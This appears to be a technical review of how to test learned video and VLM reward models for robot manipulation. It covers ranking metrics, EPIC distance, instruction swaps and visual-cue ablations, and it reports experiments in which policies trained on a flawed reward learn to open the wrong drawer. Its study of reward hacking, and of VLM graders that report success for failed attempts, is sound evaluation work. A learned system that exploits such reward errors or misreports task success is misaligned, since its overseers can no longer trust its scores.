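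Liang and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between VOC and τ on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. An ordinary VLM fine-tuned on RoboFAC had a VOC of 0.73 and a τ of 0.10. Robometer, which was not fine-tuned on it, had a lower VOC of 0.65 but a higher τ of 0.44. Choosing between them by VOC would favour the fine-tuned VLM, even though it could barely recognise a failure.

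Ranking tests also don't measure calibration, meaning whether scores have the right absolute values. If every success ends at 0.4 and every failure at 0.3, τ is perfect, but a detector that ends the attempt when the score reaches 0.6 would never end one. Measuring the gap between the final scores of successes and failures helps too. On the same recordings, successes ended 0.08 higher than failures for the version of Robometer trained on progress alone, and 0.32 higher for the full version.

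To check that the score falls when an attempt goes backwards, the tester can play a demonstration in reverse. This would be an easy test for Robometer, though, because it was trained on reversed clips. A recording of a real drop is better evidence. In one from Liang and colleagues, a robot drops a marker near a pen holder, and Robometer's score falls sharply while RoboReward's stays high. However, a single chosen video can't show how often either happens.

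### Changing the instruction

A reward can recognise that something went well without using the instruction at all. To find out, the tester keeps the video fixed and changes the sentence. For the drawer, two videos and two instructions are enough:

| Video | "open the middle drawer" | "open the upper drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Upper drawer opens | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In each column the matching video scores higher, so the model would get a perfect score on a ranking test, even though the wrong video gets nearly as much reward. Liang and colleagues measure this by dividing the matching video's score by its column's total and averaging the results. Here that gives 0.9/1.7 and 0.9/1.6, which average 0.55. A model that ignored the sentence and gave both videos the same score would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

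In this test on successful videos from the new recordings, Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the other models. The tasks were drawn at random, so the result mostly shows that the models can tell different activities apart. A test of whether they can distinguish neighbouring drawers has to include both drawers on purpose.

The comparison should be between videos scored against the same instruction, as in the columns above, because a robot in training varies its behaviour while its instruction stays fixed. Some instructions may also get higher scores than others whatever the video shows.

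Some videos don't show enough to judge progress. If the arm hides all three drawer fronts, for example, no model can determine which drawer is open. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing whether a model detects such cases, because a model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even when its average error is low. A simple version of this test is to add clips in which the arm blocks the view and check that the score doesn't jump to success.

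### Do these tests predict a good policy?

A few studies have compared offline scores with what a robot later learned. Lee and colleagues took reward models from several stages of training, measured their error on held-out attempts at three simulated tasks, and trained policies with each. More accurate rewards gave better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But most of the models were the same network at different stages of training, and they were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so the correlation could be weaker across different kinds of reward or on new tasks.

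In a test of two reward models on a real arm, the one with the lower error on RoboRewardBench trained better policies on both tasks. With only two models, this agreement between the benchmark and the robot results could easily be luck.

For VOC, the most direct evidence comes from seven real two-armed tasks. Ma and colleagues used GVL's scores to weight demonstrations and compared the resulting policy with one that copied all actions equally. Each policy had ten trials per task, with partial credit on some:

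| Task | VOC | Change in successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | +2 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 0 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | +2.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | +1 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | −2.3 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | −2 |

Across all seven tasks, the correlation between VOC and the change is 0.82, but among the five tasks with a VOC above 0.4, it is close to zero. So a very low VOC seems to be a useful warning, but above 0.4, a higher VOC doesn't reliably mean a better policy. Similarly, better frame ordering did not always give a better reward in the HOLD networks of Alakuijala and colleagues. The seven-task experiment also only reweighted successful demonstrations, where errors in the reward do much less harm than in trial-and-error learning.

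Liang and colleagues compared three versions of Robometer trained only on simulated data. The version trained on progress alone had a VOC of 0.96 and a τ of 0.63 on unseen tasks. Adding comparisons lowered the VOC to 0.90 but raised τ to 0.74, and adding failed attempts as well raised the VOC to 0.98 and τ to 0.92. On both tasks, policies learned faster with this last version than with the other two. They chose tasks that a robot eventually learns from a success signal alone, so the experiment measured learning speed but didn't test whether a bad reward could stop the robot from learning.

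Together, these studies support including failures in the tests, though none covers more than a few tasks. A good policy doesn't prove that the reward is good, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the result also depends on exploration, the policy network and how the scene is reset.

### Why a low average error is not a guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that for any limit on a learned reward's average error, however small, there are data distributions on which a reward can meet the limit and the policy that maximises it still performs very badly. This happens because an error too rare to affect the average can become common during policy training.

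Suppose a test set has 1,000 rollouts from a policy that rarely touches the upper drawer:

| Outcome | Rollouts | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 170 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing opens | 825 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper drawer opens | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The average error is low, at (170 × 0.1 + 5 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.022, but the policy with the highest learned reward opens the upper drawer every time. Its learned reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so the average error on its own rollouts is 1.

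Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error does guarantee a good policy if the data give every situation some probability. In the example, "low enough" means below 0.005. For the upper drawer to score at least as high as the middle one, the errors on those two outcomes must add up to at least 1, and the smallest overall error that allows this comes from being completely wrong about the five rare rollouts. If the upper drawer opened in only one rollout in 100,000, the error would have to be below 0.00001. By comparison, RoboReward 8B's error on RoboRewardBench is about 17% of the grading range.

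The correlation of 0.83 is compatible with this theorem, because more accurate rewards may give better policies on average even if any one of them can still contain a rare error that a policy can exploit. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, so keeping the robot near its initial behaviour doesn't restore a general guarantee.

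Collecting more failures helps, but slowly. If a model gives low scores to all 20 wrong-drawer rollouts in a test, the true rate of high scores could still be as much as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 such rollouts, all scored low, the limit is about 1%. Both limits apply only to rollouts like those in the test.

### Distances between reward functions

Average error can also be too strict, because two rewards can differ greatly and still lead to the same behaviour. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the reward at every step but not the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a distance that ignores differences caused by shaping.

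EPIC first removes any shaping from both rewards. For a step from scene s to scene s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S and S′ are scenes and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If R contains a shaping term, the extra terms cancel it, apart from a constant. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is

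√( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfectly negative one. Doubling one of the rewards has no effect.

With a discount below 1, removing the shaping from VIP's reward leaves a constant plus a multiple of the closeness to the goal image after each step. If the true reward is 1 whenever the middle drawer is open and 0 otherwise, ρ is the correlation between that closeness and the drawer being open. A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5.

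EPIC is much harder to apply to most video rewards, for several reasons:

- It needs the true reward for every step, which a real kitchen doesn't provide.
- It needs rewards for steps between randomly paired scenes, such as a shut drawer in one frame and an open drawer with the arm elsewhere in the next. A video model trained on continuous footage may give meaningless scores to such jumps.
- Robometer and similar models use several earlier frames, so two scenes and an action don't determine the score.
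- The distance depends on which steps the tester chooses. If they all come from successful demonstrations, an error about the upper drawer never appears.

In a simulator, where the true reward is available and the software can place the drawer and arm anywhere, EPIC may be worth computing for rewards that score single images. For a real arm, it is more practical to test the reward on labelled failures and changed instructions.

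### A checklist

For the drawer, a reasonable order of work is:

1. Record attempts with the robot's own camera and have a person label the outcomes. Include rollouts from the initial policy, since training starts there, and stage any important failure that is missing.
2. Plot the score for about ten successes. Reject the reward if the score barely changes from start to finish, or if it rises while the image stays still.
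3. Compute VOC on the successes. If it is near zero, move the camera before blaming the model, and don't use small differences in VOC to choose between rewards.
4. Compare the final scores of successes with each kind of failure separately. Watch the highest-scoring failures, because an average can hide them.
5. Score the wrong-drawer videos with the original instruction, then swap the instructions. The matching video should win by more than the score normally varies between similar attempts.
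6. Check any success threshold on attempts that played no part in choosing it.
7. Save the test set and keep adding to it. Once training starts, label some of the new rollouts by hand and repeat steps 4 and 5, since the original recordings can't contain behaviour the policy has yet to learn.

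## Finding out whether the reward follows appearance or completion

A high score for a failed attempt shows that the reward is wrong, but not what the network is responding to. If a slipped grasp on the middle drawer scores 0.8, the cause could be the closed gripper, the arm's position or a shadow on the chest, and each needs a different fix.

### The cues that training picks up

A network trained to order frames can learn any cue that changes steadily through a clip. The earlier 100-frame clip has 60 frames of searching and 40 of pulling, so 1,770 of its 4,950 pairs of frames, or 36%, come entirely from the search. The drawer is shut in both frames of these pairs, so the network can order them only by using another cue, such as the hand's approach. If the person also leaned steadily closer to the chest throughout, a network that followed only the resulting camera drift could order all 4,950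 pairs, and would do better on this clip than a network that followed only the drawer.

The main cues of this kind, with an example of each, are:

| Cue | In clips of people | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hand or arm | The hand moves towards the handle | The arm hovers at the handle of a shut drawer |
| Camera motion | The person leans in and turns to the chest | A wrist camera gets closer to the chest |
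| Lighting and background | The person's shadow spreads over the drawers | Somebody switches on a lamp |
| Object hidden by the gripper | Fingers cover the drawer front just before it moves | The gripper hides whether the drawer is open |
| Final pose that resembles success | The clip ends with a closed hand drawn back | The gripper closes on air and draws back |

A misleading visual cue matters more if the policy can control it. A policy can't switch on a lamp or move a fixed camera, so these cues mostly add reward errors that it can't learn to exploit. It does control where the arm goes, what the gripper covers and how the attempt ends, and with a wrist camera it also controls the view. Training can reinforce any of these behaviors if they raise the reward, even if they don't help complete the task.

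### The drawer in numbers

Suppose the goal photograph shows the middle drawer open with the arm beside it. At the start, the drawer is shut and the arm is parked to one side. Between the two images, moving the arm changes 14,400 pixels and opening the drawer changes 2,500. If the two areas don't overlap and every changed pixel differs by 1, the distance to the goal image is the square root of the number of pixels that differ:

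| Arm | Drawer | Pixels that differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | Shut | 16,900 | 130 |
| In its goal position | Shut | 2,500 | 50 |
| Parked | Open | 14,400 | 120 |
| In its goal position | Open | 0 | 0 |

Moving only the arm reduces the distance by 80, or 62% of the range, while opening only the drawer reduces it by 10, or 8%. A robot that moves its arm but leaves the drawer shut therefore scores much better than one that opens the drawer and parks its arm again.

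A learned embedding can weight pixels unequally, but for the drawer to count as much as the arm here, a drawer pixel would need nearly six times the weight of an arm pixel in the squared distance. If the arm counts for more, a policy may move the arm into place and leave the drawer shut, as HOLD's policy did.

A goal image of the open drawer with the arm parked causes the opposite problem. The distance starts at 50 and rises to 130 as the arm reaches the drawer. It is still 120 once the drawer is open, and falls to zero only when the arm returns to its parked position. A robot rewarded for getting closer to this image would lose reward for approaching the handle.

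### Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5

Large VLMs can make similar mistakes without a goal photograph. Lee and colleagues show three attempts that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, graded badly on the scale from 1 to 5. They also asked the model to describe each video in detail:

| Task | What happened | Grade | The model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper dropped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut | 5 | The fingers close on the handle and the arm drags the box |
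| Pull the drawer out | The drawer opened | 2 | The gripper ends up in front of the handle, ready to grasp it |
| Put a toy monkey on a yellow towel | The gripper held the monkey above the towel | 5 | The gripper lowers the monkey onto the towel |

In the first and third videos, the arm finishes roughly where a successful arm would, and the description includes an event missing from the video. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. The description of the second video has a different weakness, as it stops before the drawer moves. But the descriptions came from a separate prompt, so they may not reflect what determined the grades. Three selected videos also can't show how often such errors occur.

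The model's average error on RoboRewardBench was 0.300 grades on one group of recordings and 2.070 on another, in which a two-armed robot reaches for towels and unfolds them. Always answering 3 would never be wrong by more than 2 grades, so the model did worse on the towels than a constant answer would have. The groups differ in robot, camera and task at once, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which difference caused the errors.

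### DiTaR

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, changed one visual factor at a time. They argue that rewards learned from video respond to camera shifts, lighting and background because nothing in their training separates these from the task. Their method, DiTaR, tries to make that separation before it computes a reward:

1. A fixed video network compresses a clip of five frames into one code for its start and another for what follows.
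2. An encoder and a decoder learn to reconstruct the second code from the first, the task sentence and a small extra vector. The sentence already describes the task, so the small vector should mostly hold what the sentence leaves out, such as the lighting.
3. Both networks are then frozen, and the decoder no longer receives the sentence. A second encoder learns a new vector from the video to take its place. This vector has to supply what the sentence supplied, so Li and colleagues treat it as the task-relevant part.
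4. Another network learns to recover this vector from a noisy copy, given the previous frames and the sentence.

DiTaR converts the error e in the last step to a compatibility score, exp(−e). The reward is the change in that score over four frames. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.82 and the reward is 0.21.

To test the reward, Li and colleagues altered the picture in expert videos while leaving the task execution unchanged. They compared DiTaR with VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND, a network that predicts progress. A reward that ignored appearance would change by 0%, but the measured changes were:

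| Videos | Alteration | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | Camera shifted | 24.3% | 44.6% | 42.8% | 59.5% |
| MetaWorld | Camera turned by 8° | 28.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% | 55.0% |
| MetaWorld | Heavy lighting change | 19.4% | 49.7% | 39.3% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | Camera shifted | 4.2% | 10.2% | 32.3% | 60.8% |
| Real robot | Camera turned by 8° | 4.3% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
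| Real robot | Heavy lighting change | 1.6% | 29.5% | 21.0% | 10.2% |

DiTaR changed least every time. The methods can't be compared as precisely as the percentages suggest, because each percentage depends on where that reward has its zero. For example, adding a constant to VIPER's reward would change its percentages without changing how strongly it responds to light.

Turning the camera by 8° changed DiTaR's reward about as much as scrambling the order of events. Cutting the MetaWorld videos into chunks and shuffling them lowered the reward by 28.9%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because rises and falls can cancel in the shuffling figure but not in the camera figure.

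Another test repeated frames, which made the robot appear to stand still. DiTaR's reward fell by 21.1% on the Bridge recordings and 26.4% on real-robot videos, while VIPER's rose by 7.0% and 5.3%. This agrees with the earlier finding that VIPER's video model assigns high likelihood to scenes that don't move.

Li and colleagues then trained policies on 12 MetaWorld and 4 ManiSkill tasks, both in simulation. Every policy also received the simulator's success signal and a bonus for exploring. Final success rates, in percent, were:

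| Learned reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

In five of the six comparisons, adding one of the older learned rewards made performance worse. DiTaR's advantage over them may come partly from its data, because it trained on several large robot collections plus a little footage from both simulators, while the others trained only on expert videos of the test tasks. An ablation that replaced the two-stage procedure with a plain encoder is more informative. MetaWorld success fell from 94.3% to 67.2%, and opening a drawer was among the tasks with the largest drops. The plain encoder also trained without the sentence, so the drop could be due to removing the two stages, the language, or both.

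They also used each reward to relabel 150 demonstrations on a real arm and trained policies offline. DiTaR's policies succeeded in 25 of 30 trials across three tasks, and policies trained with the next best reward, ReWiND, succeeded in 13.

Li and colleagues moved the camera and changed the light, but they did not test the most important case for the drawer, in which the arm reaches its usual final position while the object stays put. DiTaR's procedure might not remove the arm's position as a cue anyway. The sentence "open the drawer" predicts the arm's movement almost as well as the drawer's, so the task-relevant vector probably contains both. DiTaR also measures whether a movement looks typical of the task, not how far open the drawer is. It still relies on the simulator's success signal, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. It was not trained on human video, although they suggest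 egocentric footage as a next step.

### How far apart hands and grippers are

A direct way to measure the embodiment gap is to take a frame of a person partway through a task and look for the most similar robot frame. If the network represents the state of the task, the two frames should show the same stage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, ran this test on ten pairs of recordings from RH20T, a dataset in which people and robots do the same tasks. They ran it again on four tasks they had filmed themselves, with 100 human frames in each test. The numbers of correct matches were:

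| Network | RH20T | Own recordings |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 14 | 36 |
| R3M after matching whole videos (HRAlign) | 22 | 43 |
| R3M after matching frames (FLTA) | 43 | 61 |
| D4R, pre-trained on still photographs | 15 | 42 |
| D4R after matching frames (FLTA) | 39 | 56 |

Based on the published stage lengths, a robot frame picked at random from the RH20T recordings would be a correct match roughly 12% to 25% of the time, depending on whether the human frames include ones outside the labelled stages. R3M's 14 correct matches are therefore about what guessing would give, and no better than the result from the network trained on photographs, even though R3M learned from thousands of hours of human video. This is strong evidence that training on human video doesn't by itself make a hand and a gripper interchangeable, at least in R3M. The test didn't include VIP or LIV.

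The recordings also differ in timing. Across 63,830 pairs, the robot's action typically took 2.12 times as long as the person's. On average, 31.7% of the human video passed before the action began, compared with 2.6% of the robot video. If both videos ended with the action, the frames 31.7% of the way through would show the person about to start and the robot 30% through its movement. Labels based on elapsed time would give both frames the same progress.

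FLTA, the frame-matching method in the table, allows for these differences. It samples eight frames from each video and matches every human frame to several robot frames, giving more weight to those that look similar and come at a similar point in the video. With the settings for R3M, a robot frame four places away needs a similarity 0.14 higher than one in the same place to get equal weight, before a final normalisation. A penalty discourages matches from running backwards, but they may stay in the same place or skip ahead. Training adjusts only 53,100 of the network's parameters and takes about 13 hours on one graphics card.

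Zhang and colleagues used the adapted networks as input to policies, not as rewards. With R3M, average success on 23 unfamiliar simulated tasks rose from about 12% to 18%, but nearly two thirds of the gain came from one task, taking off a lid. On a real arm, success with D4R rose from 29% to 56% across four tasks. An earlier method, XIRL, built rewards from this kind of matching, so there is no obvious obstacle to using FLTA's frames the same way.

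Better matching between human and robot recordings would still not make the score track how far the drawer has opened. In every pair, the hand and the gripper are at the handle at the same stage of the task, so a network can match them by position alone, without detecting whether the drawer has moved.

### Masking the arm and tracking the object

Masking removes the arm's pixels from the comparison. In the drawer example, the distance would then be 50 when the drawer is shut and 0 when it is open, as long as the arm doesn't cover any of the drawer. But the arm has to touch the drawer, and it covers part of the drawer when it does. If it covers half of the 2,500 pixels that differ between a shut and an open drawer, only 1,250 remain and the distance falls to 35, so the robot could earn reward by holding its arm in front of a shut drawer.

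Painting over the arm in the image with the last clear view of the drawer removes this loophole, but it delays the reward because the score can't rise until the drawer is visible again. Both methods also remove any credit for approaching the handle, which a robot may need early in training. A separate reward for reaching the handle could restore that credit.

Escontrela and colleagues obtained more stable policies in Pong by masking the scoreboard. That supports masking distractions, but an arm is much harder to mask than a scoreboard, which stays in one place and never covers the ball. The evidence for XIPER, which redraws the robot instead of removing it, covers only small visual differences in simulation.

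Tracking points on the drawer front leaves the arm out of the score without hiding the arm's actions. The reward from predicted motion, which has worked on real robots, works this way. If the camera shakes, software can subtract the motion of background points. The gripper can still cover the tracked points, and someone has to place them on the middle drawer, not the upper one. For a single known object, tracking is probably the most direct remedy, but it is less suited to tasks such as wiping a table, where no one object's position defines success.

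### Adding cameras and robot data

A second camera helps most when the gripper blocks the first. In Zhang and colleagues' real-robot tests, the best policy lifted the lid off a pot in only 15% of attempts. They attributed this partly to their single camera, which stood diagonally behind the robot and often had a poor view of the small lid. A second camera can also help in training. Sermanet and colleagues' robot learned to pour only when the reward was trained on two views.

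Suppose two networks, each using a different camera, wrongly give a high score to a shut drawer in 10% of attempts. Requiring both scores to be high cuts the error rate to 1% if their errors are independent. But if both networks base their scores on the arm's position, they fail on the same attempts and the rate stays near 10%. Extra cameras therefore help much more when an object is hidden from one view than when the arm's position is misleading.

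Fine-tuning on robot data is the best-supported remedy for the embodiment gap in a reward. LIV's planning success rose sharply in both simulated benchmarks after fine-tuning on robot recordings. For FrankaKitchen, the recordings were only 12,500 steps of scripted demonstrations of five tasks. Before fine-tuning, the distances to the goal image and to the sentence followed very different curves. Afterwards, both fell almost in a straight line and ended close together. Ma and colleagues plotted these curves on the same demonstrations they had used for fine-tuning, so the curves don't show how well the improvement carries over to new recordings.

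Successful demonstrations teach the network what a gripper looks like, but in every one of them the arm reaches the object before the task is done, so the arm's position remains a reliable cue. The MetaWorld data instead contained a million steps of random movement, with captions based on what had happened in the simulator. Random movement includes many cases where the arm moves near an object without achieving anything. This could weaken the cue, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of data on one benchmark. For the drawer, a few dozen recordings of the arm pulling back with an empty gripper would probably be more useful than the same number of extra successes.

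### Changing one thing at a time

The surest way to find out what a score follows is to change one visual factor while the drawer stays where it is. For a reward that scores single images, this takes an afternoon with the robot's own camera:

1. Photograph the same scene ten times without changing anything and score each picture. The spread is the noise, and smaller changes mean nothing.
2. Open the drawer by hand in four equal stages, with the arm parked, and score each stage. The difference between shut and fully open is the unit for everything that follows.
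3. Shut the drawer and move the arm through five positions, including its position in the goal image. Repeat with the drawer open.
4. Return the arm to its parked position and change the lamp, the camera angle and the objects on top of the chest, one at a time.
5. Cover part of the drawer front with a piece of card, first with the drawer shut and then with it open.
6. Divide each change in score by the unit from step 2.

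In the pixel example, moving the arm changes the distance by 80 with the drawer shut and by 120 with it open, an average of 100. Opening the drawer changes it by 10 or 50, an average of 30. The score is therefore more than three times as sensitive to the arm as to the drawer. These averages don't show whether a shut drawer can score better than an open one, so the tester should also compare the best score for any shut drawer with the worst score for any open one. Here the reward fails because the distance can be as low as 50 with the drawer shut and as high as 120 with it open.

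Rewards that score video need to be tested with clips instead of photographs. In one useful clip, the drawer is fastened shut and the robot replays the commands of a successful attempt, so the arm makes roughly the right movement but nothing opens. In a second clip, the arm stays still while someone out of view pulls the drawer open with a thread. A score that follows completion should stay low in the first clip and rise in the second. The second clip looks unlike anything in the training data, so a low score there is less worrying than a high score in the first.

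Editing existing recordings, as Li and colleagues did, is quicker and works well for lighting, zoom and small camera turns. It works less well for moving the arm, because that requires inventing whatever the arm was hiding. The test should also include an open upper drawer above a shut middle one, since a failure involving the wrong object can match a success in almost every other way.

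## What happens when a policy optimizes the reward

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward can have a very low average error on recorded rollouts and still train a bad policy. Experiments with planners and robot policies show how optimization favors behavior that the reward scores too highly, which makes these errors common.

### More search finds more errors

If one candidate action sequence in a hundred ends in an image that the network scores far too highly, a planner that compares 32 candidates has a 28% chance of including at least one such sequence, and a planner that compares 128 has a 72% chance. The second planner encounters the network's mistakes more often, even though the network is equally accurate in both cases.

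When Ma and colleagues gave their FrankaKitchen planner more candidates, success with VIP's reward rose from about 30% to 44%, while success with rewards from R3M and an ordinary image-recognition network often fell. They attribute the drops to many high-scoring points in these other rewards that are unrelated to progress, which a stronger planner is more likely to find.

Another network, trained on Ego4D to fill in hidden parts of images, also improved with more search but stayed far below VIP. So improvement with more search is a good sign, but it is not enough to show that a reward is good. The planner also looked only 12 actions ahead, whereas a policy that practises for thousands of attempts can reach many more situations and keeps what it learns from one attempt to the next.

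### When the reward rises and the task is never done

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut assembly task, using a VLM's prediction of success as the only reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often classified an attempt as successful too early, for example when the gripper had only picked up the nut.

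False successes are especially harmful early in training, when real ones are rare. On a can-moving task, the VLM accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of unfinished ones. If it made the same errors on 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, it would reward 50 successes and 248 failures. More than four in five rewards would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

The remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the VLM's instruction and leaves the VLM itself alone:

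1. Record a few demonstrations, label when each one succeeds, and cut each into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different frames. Most of the clips show an unfinished task.
2. Give a second VLM examples of clips that the first one judged wrongly, and ask it for a better instruction.
3. Keep the new instruction if it raises the share of unfinished clips rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips accepted.
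4. Repeat this 100 times, run the whole search ten times, and use the best instruction found.

With three demonstrations of the can task, false successes fell from 26.1% to zero, and the share of real successes accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the policy would now get about 34 rewards, all correct. But these rates were measured on the same clips used in the search, so they are probably worse on new attempts.

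Because finished clips have little weight in the formula in step 3, an instruction that made the VLM reject everything would score 1.000, close to the new instruction's 1.007. Gumbsch and colleagues ran several searches because a search that found such an instruction rarely went on to find a better one.

The best instructions described what success should look like and which details to ignore. One instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because this matched how the VLM perceived the scene. Sensitivity to wording can also be harmful. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction led to contradictory rewards for the same trajectory.

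On four simulated tasks, policies trained with Demo2Reward succeeded up to 40% more often than policies trained with the original instruction. A real arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with Demo2Reward as with a hand-defined success test. But the search used only successful demonstrations and clips of their beginnings, before the task was finished. For the drawer task, this footage would never show the upper drawer opening, so the search could not correct a VLM that accepted this as success.

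### Training a policy to open the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied that kind of error directly. In their drawer task, a failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. In their second task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies nearby. Stacking the decoy counts as a wrong-object failure.

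Each drawer policy started from a network trained on demonstrations and practised for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, the reward model scored eight frames from it. One group of policies used Robometer's success probability, another used RoboReward's expected grade, and a third used Robometer's published recipe. A control group used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues counted the outcomes using the simulator's measurements, which the reward models never had access to.

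The initial policy started at 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures. Over 512 test attempts per policy, training changed these rates by the following percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

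Judged by success alone, all four rewards worked. But with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose in every run, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the simulator's measure gave a similar result. Across eight runs with each reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the simulator's measure, with a margin of 3.3. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

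In a separate set of drawer attempts, the recipe's success check accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average versus step 295 for successes, so a policy could end the per-step penalty sooner by opening the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues also ran a second starting policy, which had already been trained against learned rewards, from the same 512 starting conditions before and after five Robometer training runs. Of the attempts that had ended in failures other than wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, though not always the right one.

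The count of wrong-object failures also leaves out successful attempts that pull the upper drawer out along with the middle one. When training began from the first starting policy, the share of all attempts that pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's measure.

### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a real chest built to match the simulated one. None of the policies trained further on the robot. Each row below covers 120 trials, and the two trained rows combine three training runs of 40 trials each:

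| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training more than doubled wrong-object failures. The three policies trained with Robometer had 9, 11 and 9 such failures in 40 trials each, while the other three trained policies had 3, 5 and 4. This gap of 14.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Success was 6.7 points higher with Robometer, but with a margin of 9.2 points, the difference is too uncertain to count as an improvement.

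These trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real arm. They did not test training against real camera images, but Robometer seems to make the same mistake on those. On videos of the initial policy, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures. The first two averages are rough because there were only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

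### How good accuracy hides the error

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a reward separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 512 attempts by the initial drawer policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures but 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

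The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, and Robometer's AUROC against the others was 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.759. Adding more attempts from the same policy to the test set would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

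Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Across nearly 21,000 attempts by that policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.813. Between successes and wrong-object failures it was only 0.372, so attempts on the wrong drawer usually scored higher than successes. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues kept the videos fixed and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", it still gave videos of the middle drawer opening a higher average score (0.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (0.60). Its scores apparently depended on whether a drawer opened, but not on whether it was the correct one. RoboReward made the same mistake.

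### Why outcomes that score above average grow

The reward does not need to prefer the wrong drawer for wrong-object failures to increase. To see why, suppose that training looks for a policy π with a high average score r but charges it for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

maximise E[ r ] − β KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The expectation is over rollouts of π. A large β makes moving away expensive, so it means weak optimization. Writing out the KL divergence gives a sum over all possible rollouts τ:

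Σ π(τ) [ r(τ) − β ln( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) ]

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot raise this sum. The derivative with respect to π(τ) must therefore be the same for every rollout:

r(τ) − β ln( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) − β = constant

Solving for π(τ) gives the exponential reweighting rule,

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy produces the same rollouts as the initial one, but it produces high-scoring rollouts more often.

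When 1/β is small, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of a type of outcome is then multiplied by roughly

1 + (average score of that outcome − average score of all rollouts) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of all rollouts. It doesn't have to score above the successes.

The drawer task gives a worked example. Robometer's average score on the initial policy's rollouts was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Let every rollout score exactly the average for its type, and set 1/β to 2:

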